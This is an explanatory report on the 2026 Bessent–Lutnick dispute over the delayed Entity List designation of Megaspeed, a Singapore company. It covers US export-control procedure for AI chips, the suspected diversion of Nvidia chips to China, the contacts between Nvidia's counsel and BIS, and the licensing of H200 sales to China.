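# The Bessent–Lutnick dispute over Megaspeed and Nvidia chip exports

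## How the United States controls AI chip exports, and who decides

The Bessent–Lutnick dispute is a disagreement within President Trump's cabinet over why the United States took until 23 November 2026 to blacklist Megaspeed International. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia AI chips and was suspected of passing some of them to China. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, Defense and State Departments and the Office of the US Trade Representative had favored blacklisting for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he added, pointing to the department run by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Mollman, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no criminal charges against it or Nvidia had become public by early December 2026.

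Whether Commerce alone could have acted, or alone could have stood in the way, depends on how the export rules divide the work.

### The agency, the reasons and the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency led by Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules determine which goods need an export license, for which recipients and for what uses. A license is the government's permission for a particular export that the rules would otherwise forbid. The EAR also apply to goods after they leave the United States, so a company that sends American chips from Malaysia to a third country, or transfers them to another company inside Malaysia, may need a license. BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to change the regulations without advance notice or public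 comment, according to a chip rule in the Federal Register (2026).

BIS first put controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS justified the controls by saying that advanced chips train AI models that can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It wrote that China wants the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

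From the start, the 2022 rule faced the objection that it was too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American sellers. A member of Congress passed on this warning from a constituent, and BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put only American companies at a disadvantage and meant to keep its controls as focused as possible. The aims of denying China computing power and keeping American companies in the lead have conflicted ever since.

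Of the three Nvidia products that matter here, the H100 is the oldest. The H200 has essentially the same processor with more and faster memory. Blackwell, the next generation, has both faster memory and a faster processor. Memory speed is a useful measure because an AI chip can only calculate as fast as data reaches it. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 3,350 gigabytes per second, the H200 at 4,800 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, at about 8,000.

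Until January 2026 the rules treated all three much alike. A sale to China needed a license, and BIS reviewed the application under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless there was a strong reason to grant. The January rule in the Federal Register then treated the H200 and Blackwell differently. Chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000 (roughly, operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved) became eligible for case-by-case review when exported from the United States to China, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing.

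### When a sale needed a license

From 17 November 2023 a seller of these chips had to check where they were going and also who was behind the buyer.

The destination check uses the country groups in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The groups that matter for chips are D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). The 2023 rule required a license for shipments to countries in any of these groups, except some that also belong to groups of closer partners. China is in all three groups, while Malaysia and Singapore are in none.

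With that alone, a Chinese company could have avoided the controls by putting its servers in Malaysia, so the 2023 rule added a headquarters test. In § 744.23 of the EAR, as it stood in 2024, BIS required a license even for destinations that otherwise needed none if the chips were for a company that was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or had its ultimate parent there. The example in the text is a Chinese cloud provider operating outside China. License applications for such companies faced a presumption of denial. The prohibition applied when the seller had "knowledge" of these facts at the time of export, which matters if a customer conceals its owners.

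Suppose that in 2024 a Singaporean-owned data-center operator orders H100s for a building in Malaysia. The destination doesn't trigger a license requirement, because Malaysia is not on the relevant lists. The headquarters test doesn't trigger one either, because the operator and its ultimate parent are both headquartered in Singapore. The seller can therefore ship the chips without applying to BIS for a license.

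If the same operator had a Chinese parent company, the seller would have to apply for a license and should expect a refusal, even if the chips were to stay in Malaysia permanently. The chips, the building and the Singapore address would be the same.

The Singapore-owned operator still needs a license to send the chips on to China, because that is a reexport, and the requirement applies whoever owns the company. Sending them without a license is diversion, which means passing exported goods to a user or use that the rules do not allow. A sale to a Singapore company could therefore lead to a violation if the company has a Chinese parent that the seller should have known about, or if the chips are later diverted. The suspicions about Megaspeed have involved both. Senator Tom Cotton (2025), in a letter asking Lutnick to investigate, called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company that he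 described as owned by the Chinese government.

The rules became harder to read in 2025. In January the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going anywhere in the world and incorporated the headquarters test into it. In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, but eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, current to June 2026, still has a paragraph headed "Worldwide license requirement". Someone reading only the code would conclude that even the Singapore-owned operator needed a license for Malaysia, although in practice BIS was not demanding one.

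Exporters asked whether the headquarters test had also lapsed. BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that it had not. The test predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule's additions did not affect it. As in the worked example, ownership therefore determined whether a shipment to Malaysia needed a license during the years when Megaspeed was buying chips.

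### How a company gets onto the Entity List

Some export controls depend on a buyer's country group or the location of its headquarters. The Entity List, which the press calls the trade blacklist, is the Commerce Department's list of named foreign parties to which exports need a license. A company of any nationality can be listed, but the provision for listing on national security and foreign policy grounds may not be used against Americans.

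The government can add a party to the Entity List on broad grounds. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, it needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The section's examples include obstructing an end-use check (an inspection abroad to see whether exported goods are where, and with whom, they should be) and conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR. Risk alone is enough, and the section doesn't require a conviction, an indictment or proof that any chips reached China. Megaspeed's eventual listing rested on risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule.

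BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* assigns the decision about who goes on the list to the End-User Review Committee, rather than to BIS alone. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes representatives of State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate, the Treasury". CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement, which the site last checked for updates on 6 August 2026, has the same wording, so this was the procedure during the months that Bessent was talking about.

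Any participating agency may start a listing by submitting a proposal to the chair. According to BIS's public FAQ, a member agency can recommend a change at any time, without waiting for the committee's annual review of the list. The chair circulates the proposal to the other members, who must vote within 30 days of its first circulation unless they unanimously agree to postpone. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry must be unanimous.

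An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and then to the president. Executive Order 12981 sets who sits on those two bodies and how quickly they must act. If the members do not reach a majority by the deadline at any stage, the matter goes up a level anyway. A final decision counts as clearance from every member agency, including those that voted against it. The chair then passes it to BIS, which drafts the new entry for publication.

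This text partly supports Bessent's remark. Commerce receives the proposals, circulates them and drafts the result, but it has no veto. Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, paraphrased the remark as meaning that only Commerce could restrict Megaspeed, which is wrong for the Entity List.

Once a proposal was in circulation, Commerce could not have defeated it by voting no. Of the four agencies that Bessent named, State and Defense have seats on the committee, the Treasury has one if it takes part, and the Trade Representative's office has none. With the Treasury taking part, the three agencies would have three of the five votes, a majority even if Commerce and Energy were opposed. Without the Treasury, State and Defense would have two votes out of four, and a deadlock sends the question to a higher level, eventually as far as the president.

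The 30 days begin when the chair circulates the proposal. The supplement makes the chair responsible for circulating it but sets no deadline. The right of appeal belongs to an agency dissatisfied with "the outcome of the vote", which implies that a vote has taken place. On paper, then, a chair could hold up a listing by not circulating the proposal, and the other departments would have no express remedy in the supplement, though they could complain to the White House. The supplement also sets no deadline for BIS to publish a decision.

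Who was responsible depends on what "in favor" meant. A department can favor a listing in meetings for months without filing a proposal, in which case no deadline was running and the department was partly at fault. If it did file one and the chair never circulated it, Commerce is responsible. The dates of any formal proposal and of its circulation would settle the argument.

Under § 744.16, a seller needs a BIS license for the items specified in a company's entry whenever that company is a party to the transaction, including as an intermediary or end user. Almost none of the usual license exceptions apply. The Megaspeed entries, as Bot Mutiny quotes them, cover "all items subject to the EAR", with a presumption that license applications will be denied. After a listing in those terms, a seller would need a license to ship even an ordinary American spare part to the Singapore-owned operator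 in Malaysia, which could once have received H100s without one.

A company on the list can write to the committee's chair to ask for removal. The committee's vote must be unanimous, so any one department can block removal there, but a department that wants the company off the list can then escalate the matter through the same levels, as far as the president. The company cannot appeal the final decision administratively under the EAR.

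### Refusing a license, listing a company, changing the rules

News reports tend to conflate three things the government can do, which causes most of the confusion over who could have stopped Megaspeed.

BIS and the other reviewing agencies can refuse an export license only if the sale requires one and the supplier applies. A refusal covers only the proposed export and does not put the customer on any list. If Megaspeed really was a Singapore-owned company buying for data centers in Malaysia, its suppliers had no reason to apply, but if it had a Chinese parent, they should have. "Commerce let the chips through" can therefore mean either that officials approved a sale or that no sale ever came before them.

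Listing changes that for a single company by requiring its suppliers to apply for licenses. It is also the only one of the three that requires a vote by the End-User Review Committee. BIS can also notify an individual seller that exports to a certain customer now require a license, without publishing the customer's name. Under § 744.11, such a notice is based on the same kind of evidence as a listing, and BIS must act in line with the committee's decisions. The 2024 text of § 744.23 separately allows notices when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to the uses and users that section restricts. These need only a direction from a senior BIS official, and the text mentions no committee.

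Commerce could use such a notice to restrict sales to a suspect customer without winning a vote. The notice may never become public, so a company's absence from the Entity List does not prove that its suppliers were free to sell to it.

BIS can change the rules for a whole country without making a finding about any particular company. It amends the EAR, and every seller of the item has to comply. The End-User Review Committee can approve a listing by vote, but it can only recommend an amendment, which still needs the ordinary review among agencies. Amendments can loosen controls as well as tighten them. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register eased the review of H200 exports to China but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies in other countries, such as Malaysia.

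Ten months later, BIS reversed course. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a rule in force from 19 November that requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. The Singapore-owned operator in the example needs a license under that rule even if nobody has ever suspected it of wrongdoing. Megaspeed's own listing, a separate act, followed four days later. The rule already required a license for H100s going to Malaysia, and the listing extended that requirement to everything else the company might buy under the EAR.

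## Megaspeed and the federal investigation, 2023 to 2025

Megaspeed's ownership determined whether Nvidia's chips could go to the company without a license, and that ownership changed just as Megaspeed was becoming a customer. Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road International and was later renamed, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It was a subsidiary of a Chinese game company and turned to AI cloud computing only in 2023, according to 이 (2026), in *[젠슨황 스캔들②] 세븐로드에서 메가스피드까지…46억弗 거래의 실체*. *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today, instead reports that Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023 and that it had a coveted approval from Nvidia within four days.

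A company formed in 2015 can't have won approval four days after its creation, so the four days must be counted from some event in 2023, most likely a change of ownership. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, answered questions about that year under oath before two House committees on 2 December 2026. A committee aide told him that Megaspeed's ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days before Nvidia's review, and that Megaspeed had no reported revenue at the time. Teter replied that "the diligence process did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

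That answer matters because the headquarters test applied only if the seller had "knowledge" of a Chinese parent. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from a deliberate failure to look. Nvidia's review makes it harder to argue that the company had no reason to ask more questions about the customer, though it doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew of a Chinese parent.

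The central question about Megaspeed's ownership is still who stood behind the shell company. Cotton called 7Road a government-owned cloud company, but the Korean article describes it differently. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to trace a network of companies connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. That investment does not settle the license question, which depends on where the ultimate parent was located at the time of each export. The answer depends on whether the 2023 transfer was a real sale to an owner outside China or left the shell company holding the shares for a Chinese parent.

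Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Hong Kong resident. Singapore's police investigated her as Megaspeed's then chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). By October 2025, Cotton was naming James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai, as chief executive. Tan may have replaced Huang that summer, or the titles may have meant little. The police later concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role.

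Some US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence. According to the New York Times, the allegation also went into a classified memo about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in 2026. He has acknowledged an affair with her. China denies the intelligence allegation, and Singapore's ministry said its police had not investigated her for espionage.

### What Megaspeed bought

The published figures for Megaspeed's purchases differ by a factor of almost three, at least partly because they measure different things. Cotton gave the earliest in October 2025, writing that billions of dollars' worth of chips had gone to Megaspeed, nearly two percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-center sales in the previous year. In November 2026 the Korean article put Megaspeed's dealings at $4.6 billion and described it as a big importer of Nvidia equipment. Bloomberg reported the same month that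 Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

The largest figure, $13.3 billion, comes from company records that Reuters reviewed. Stanciuc (2026) summarized the findings on 2 December in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. The figure is the value of deals for Nvidia hardware, and deals can fall through before delivery. It includes an $804 million order for Blackwell-generation GB300 systems from a supplier linked to the Chinese server maker Inspur. The records also show $3.6 billion in deposits from a unit of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company.

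The number of chips that could have reached China depends on how many were delivered. The $13.3 billion is better read as the amount Megaspeed arranged to buy than as the value of the hardware it held.

### Why investigators suspected diversion

Most of the early public grounds for suspecting Megaspeed come from a New York Times investigation of 9 October 2025, which Cotton summarized in his letter to Lutnick four days later. Megaspeed had received chips through a subsidiary of Inspur, which is under US sanctions. Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty, and the few employees told reporters they seldom saw the executives, who lived mostly in China. At a Malaysian data center, US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes.

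Each of these facts has a possible innocent explanation. A company that rents out servers needs engineers at the data center but very few office staff. Chips can sit in boxes for months while a building waits for power and cooling, and boxed chips in Malaysia have not yet gone to China, though they are easier to move than installed ones. Buying from an Inspur subsidiary may have been lawful, depending on which subsidiary it was and what restrictions applied to it at the time.

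Megaspeed's funding is harder to explain, because the company had no revenue but was ordering billions of dollars' worth of hardware. If the Alibaba deposits were advance payments for computing power, Megaspeed could have used its customers' money to buy the servers it would then rent to them.

That business would generally have been legal. The chip rules then governed where the hardware went and who owned the buyer, and a Chinese company could usually rent time on chips in Malaysia over the internet without a license. BIS did not move against the practice until November 2026. A lawful company serving Chinese customers from Malaysia would therefore have looked a lot like a smuggling operation from the outside, since both would have had Chinese executives, Chinese money, enormous orders and hardly any local staff.

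An inspector could check for diversion by counting the chips at the declared sites. If all the serial numbers sold to Megaspeed are in racks there, none of the chips have been diverted, whoever is using them. Nvidia could not do this check from its own records. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told the committees that its products have no built-in tracking and compared them to Toyota pickup trucks that end up with ISIS. He also indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority.

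More recently, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed restricted Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. The report added to the suspicion that Megaspeed had diverted chips, but investigators would need serial numbers or shipping papers linking those chips to Megaspeed's orders to prove it.

### The inquiry up to June 2025

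The Commerce and Justice Departments gave an official chronology in a joint statement, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November 2026. (The PDF is dated 16 November, so news reports use both dates.) The statement is the best source for the order of events up to June 2025, but it is also the two departments' defense of their own conduct, which was under attack. They issued it to correct what they called "inaccurate information circulating in public reporting", but did not specify which information they meant.

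The departments said Commerce opened its investigation into suspected export control violations in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. They credited the investigation to the "excellent work" of Commerce under Lutnick, but in 2024 Joe Biden was still president and Lutnick had not taken office.

US officials visited the Malaysian data center and found the boxed chips sometime before October 2025, when the Times reported the visit. The two departments left the visit out of their chronology, so the public accounts of what the officials saw come from the press and Cotton's letter. There is no public inspection report recording how many chips there were or whether anyone returned to see them installed.

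Teter testified that US authorities sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). His testimony independently supports the 2024 start date. It also means Nvidia had reason to know of official interest in its customer months before the request the departments mention.

Commerce investigators made that request in May 2025, asking Nvidia for records of "direct or indirect sales" to Megaspeed. Including indirect sales was important because much of Nvidia's hardware reaches buyers through server makers. A search of only Nvidia's own invoices could have missed chips that Megaspeed obtained through an intermediary such as the Inspur subsidiary.

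The departments then said that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but according to the House Republicans' summary, Teter said he directed Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. He told the committees that he did so because Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia into its Malaysian facilities for compliance checks, and that Nvidia did not inform the US government of the decision.

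Both dates could be right if Nvidia stopped taking new orders in June and imposed a formal block in October, but neither the departments nor the committee described two steps. A June cutoff would mean Nvidia dropped a suspect customer within weeks of the government's request, whereas an October cutoff would mean it left the account open all summer, including while its general counsel was asking BIS about the investigation, and closed it the month the Times published its findings.

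Cotton's letter does not resolve the conflict. He wrote that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling that summer. He presented this as suspicious, but a "no sell" decision in June would explain it just as well.

The block may also have been incomplete. Nvidia extended it to Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, but Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. If it didn't, Megaspeed could have kept buying Nvidia hardware from them. Teter said he told Jensen Huang about the decision to block Megaspeed "right away", but Huang had told a Senate hearing that he was not immediately aware of it. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, accused Huang of lying.

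On 24 June 2025, BIS agents visited Megaspeed for an end-use check. The two departments said the agents conducted it "in conjunction with" Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's ministry called it a voluntary "Post-Shipment Verification" and said Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed through it. Singapore's police, who had been investigating the company since February, interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport.

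Neither government has published what the check found. According to the ministry, the servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, so agents who visited Megaspeed in Singapore may not have been able to learn much. They would have met executives and seen paperwork, but the chips, if they were where they should have been, were in Malaysia.

### Teter's approach to BIS in August 2025

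What happened next is disputed. The New York Times reported on 9 November 2026 that Teter had emailed BIS officials in August 2025, saying that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them within hours to handle the matter "strictly by the book". This version comes from an unnamed Commerce official, according to a summary of the article, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), on Public Trust Tracker, a website that catalogs such allegations.

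In *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026), a Commerce official gave a similar account and added that Kessler had not "explicitly" authorized Nvidia to contact the investigators beforehand.

Teter's sworn account begins earlier, when he learned by email in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives, Raymond Teh and Jay Puri, had met with Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her. He understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, "probably" within days, and shortly afterwards told Kessler about Nvidia's "strange issue". Kessler directed him to the relevant enforcement officials. When Teter asked them about the investigation, they said it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing case.

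Teter's version is compatible with the Commerce official's if "explicitly" is taken literally. Kessler could have told Teter which officials handled such cases without telling him he could question them. Teter could have taken the answer as permission and said so in his email. But the testimony makes it hard to argue that the approach surprised Kessler. By Teter's account, the two men had talked about Megaspeed before Teter contacted the investigators, and Kessler had told him whom to contact.

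Teter's motive is less clear. He said he was trying to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia had information to offer. Nvidia has said that it routinely contacts BIS to provide information and seek guidance. But the company already had a channel for supplying information, since BIS had asked for its Megaspeed records in May, and Teter asked for news of the investigation. When the committees asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to Alice Huang, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility". She had a lot at stake in August because the Singapore police were still holding her passport.

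The Republican chairmen of the two committees, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, released the transcript on 7 December. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), they said that Nvidia had approached the government in response to Alice Huang's request for information about Singapore's investigation. This goes further than the possibility Teter conceded. The Foreign Affairs Committee's summary also has a heading about Nvidia's "involvement" in the BIS investigation, but the text below it describes a lawyer who asked questions and got no answers. Teter testified that he did not believe he had encouraged Commerce to put Megaspeed on the Entity List or discouraged it from doing so.

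YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) makes the more serious allegation that after Teter's call, investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The outlet added that Commerce had not said who gave the order. Neither the joint statement nor the House Republicans' summary supports the allegation. Even if the order existed, its purpose would be debatable, because sending every contact through the head of the agency could hinder an investigation or protect the staff from a company's lawyers.

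### A pause, a transfer or both

The Times article of 9 November opened with investigators deep into their work on Megaspeed when it "came to a sudden halt", as quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). According to the article's summary line, copied in qcp's *Commerce Dept. Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), the investigation was "transferred to the Justice Department" after an Nvidia executive contacted Commerce. Stanciuc's headline, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026), omits the transfer.

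Unnamed sources told the Times that Commerce paused its Megaspeed inquiry later in 2025 at the Justice Department's request, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department, which was running a criminal inquiry. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) also attributes the pause to that request.

The two departments have confirmed only part of this. They said that after the June check the Justice Department "took the lead role in the criminal investigation", and that it and BIS were working together. They gave no date for the change and did not mention a pause, which the Times attributed to people it did not name.

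The change probably came after Teter's emails, because BIS officials were still answering for an "ongoing investigation" in August and the Times placed the pause later in the year. The official wording, "following this enforcement action", is consistent with the Justice Department taking over a week or five months after the June check.

That order of events makes the headlines damaging to Nvidia, but it is weak evidence that Teter caused the pause. The sources who described the pause said the Justice Department asked for it. BIS can investigate violations and impose fines, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and prosecutors often ask an agency to stand back so that two sets of investigators don't question the same witnesses. If that happened here, the case became more serious. Showing that Nvidia caused the pause would require evidence that Teter's approach led to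 the Justice Department's request, and none has become public.

A pause could still have done harm, because investigators who stop work for months lose track of hardware that can cross a border in a day. The Justice Department's criminal case also did not prevent Commerce from proposing Megaspeed for the Entity List, since a listing does not require criminal charges.

Representatives Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, both Democrats, wrote to Lutnick on 19 November 2026. They asked whether BIS had halted or suspended its investigation, when and why the case had moved, and whether Nvidia had received any nonpublic information about evidence, targets or possible enforcement.

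### Singapore's complaint about American help

Singapore's investigation was separate from the American one and concerned different offenses. Police and customs officers opened it in February 2025, without a request from any other country, to find out whether several companies had made false declarations when they bought servers. Lying to a supplier or to customs about where the servers were going could be a crime in Singapore, but sending chips to China against US rules would not by itself be one, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls.

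The servers had gone to Malaysia, and the police needed records from abroad to learn whether someone had then sent them elsewhere. They particularly needed records from Supermicro, an American company that had supplied servers relevant to the case. The ministry said Supermicro gave limited cooperation. On 7 July 2025, two weeks after the check at Megaspeed, Singapore's police and prosecutors asked US authorities for help in getting the company to cooperate. From September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. As of 12 November 2026 they had received "limited information or assistance" about Supermicro.

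The complaint concerns one supplier and does not accuse Washington of refusing all help with Megaspeed. The Justice Department may have had its own reasons for saying little. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people tied to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. If that investigation was already under way in the autumn of 2025, the department would have been reluctant to share evidence from it. But the US authorities have not given this explanation, and Singapore's police had to continue without the records.

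In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offense connected with the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information about her role and barred her from re-entering Singapore. They returned her passport on 26 February, and she left the same day. It is impossible to know whether Supermicro's records would have changed the outcome, but by the time Singapore complained in public, Huang, whom both governments had interviewed, had already left the country.

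The two governments have since tried to ease tensions. Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, was in Washington on 12 and 13 November, and both sides committed to further talks on the case (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). On 24 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore was working with the United States on enforcing chip controls (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed and six people was still open, and none of the six had been in the country since it began.

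### The case becomes public in October 2025

The Times investigation of 9 October 2025 brought the suspicions to Congress's attention. In his letter of 13 October, Cotton asked Lutnick to have Commerce investigate Megaspeed, "including suspicious ownership, affiliations, or ties to U.S chip companies". He did not mention that Commerce had opened an investigation the year before, demanded Nvidia's records in May and questioned Megaspeed's chief executive in June.

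Whatever his staff had told him, Lutnick had a written warning from mid-October 2025 from Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The letter set out the boxed chips, the Inspur connection and the absent executives on a single page. Most of it was secondhand, since Cotton was relying on the newspaper, but Commerce could check the reporting against its own investigators' files.

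Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. When asked in December 2026 whether he knew of Megaspeed diverting Nvidia chips to China, Teter said, "I don't think I know that ..." As of 1 December there were no public charges or court filings against the company.

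## Commerce's chip licensing for China, November 2025 to July 2026

When Senator Cotton wrote to Lutnick about Megaspeed in October 2025, the Trump administration was negotiating a trade truce with China. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on one in South Korea at the end of that month, and it included American concessions on export controls. Over the next nine months, the Commerce Department added no Chinese company to the Entity List, suspended a rule that would have restricted thousands of Chinese companies, and licensed hundreds of thousands of Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to China.

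### The affiliates rule

Before the affiliates rule, American sellers could usually supply a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List unless the government had listed the subsidiary too. The rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 30 September 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule counted indirect stakes and combined the stakes of several listed owners. If one listed company held 30 percent of a data-center operator and another held 25 percent, sellers needed a license to supply the operator. BIS modeled the rule on the Treasury's 50 percent rule for economic sanctions, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025).

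The rule was in force for six weeks. Bessent announced its suspension in a Fox Business interview on 30 October, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff noted that the news had not come from BIS, the Commerce agency that issued the rule. The White House confirmed the suspension on 1 November, and BIS put it into effect on 10 November for one year. In return, China was to issue general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to the National Law Review. A year later Bessent said that Commerce "has the pen", though in this case he had announced the suspension before Commerce put it into effect.

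The suspension applied to all countries. BIS expected it to reduce license applications by 245 over the year, a small number for a rule that covered thousands of companies. But applications are a poor measure of a restriction's reach, because sellers who expect a refusal often don't apply.

The affiliates rule would have covered Megaspeed only if listed companies owned at least half of it, and no public evidence shows that they did. It could have mattered more for Megaspeed's suppliers. If listed Inspur companies owned at least half of the subsidiary that sold Megaspeed its servers, the rule would have restricted that subsidiary without a separate listing. But most of Megaspeed's known chip purchases came before the rule existed, so the rule's suspension can't explain them.

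BIS had scheduled the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but Kessler signed an extension of the suspension to 10 January 2027, which BIS filed on 5 November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gives the legal authority for the extra two months but no policy reason. The reason was almost certainly the truce. On 9 November China also extended its suspensions of tariffs, port fees and measures against American companies by two months. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, linked the extensions to a video call between the two countries' trade officials on 6 November, the day after BIS filed its extension.

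### Trump's approval of the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. AMD could sell its comparable MI325X. In exchange, the US government would get 25 percent, which JD Supra, a site for law firms' notes, described as a fee. BIS implemented the policy in a rule effective 15 January 2026. The rule sets the conditions for a license but does not provide for the 25 percent payment.

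An exporter that met the conditions got a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for the United States. It also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the company has shipped to American customers since the chip first went on sale, so Nvidia's limit for the H200, for example, would rise as its American sales of the chip grew.

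The chips also may not go to a military user or a company on the Entity List, and neither may use them remotely. A Chinese cloud company therefore has to screen its customers, and the exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must confirm before each shipment that the chips perform as described, though it may test a sample rather than every chip.

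BIS can check an exporter's certifications, but much of the information in them comes from the Chinese buyer. The laboratory test can confirm that the chips are H200s and not something faster, but not who will later use them in a Chinese data center.

### The arguments over selling older chips

Kessler defended the decision in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that Chinese companies able to buy good Nvidia chips will keep building on American hardware and software, leaving Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, with fewer customers and less reason to hurry. Bill Reinsch, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called a similar approach the "run-faster philosophy". The idea is that as long as the United States stays ahead, its companies can sell China their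 older chips and spend the money on developing new ones.

White House officials also believed that Huawei was catching up. According to a Bloomberg report, they had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. They also considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If China would soon have plenty of its own chips, refusing to sell it H200s would cost Nvidia revenue without denying China much computing power.

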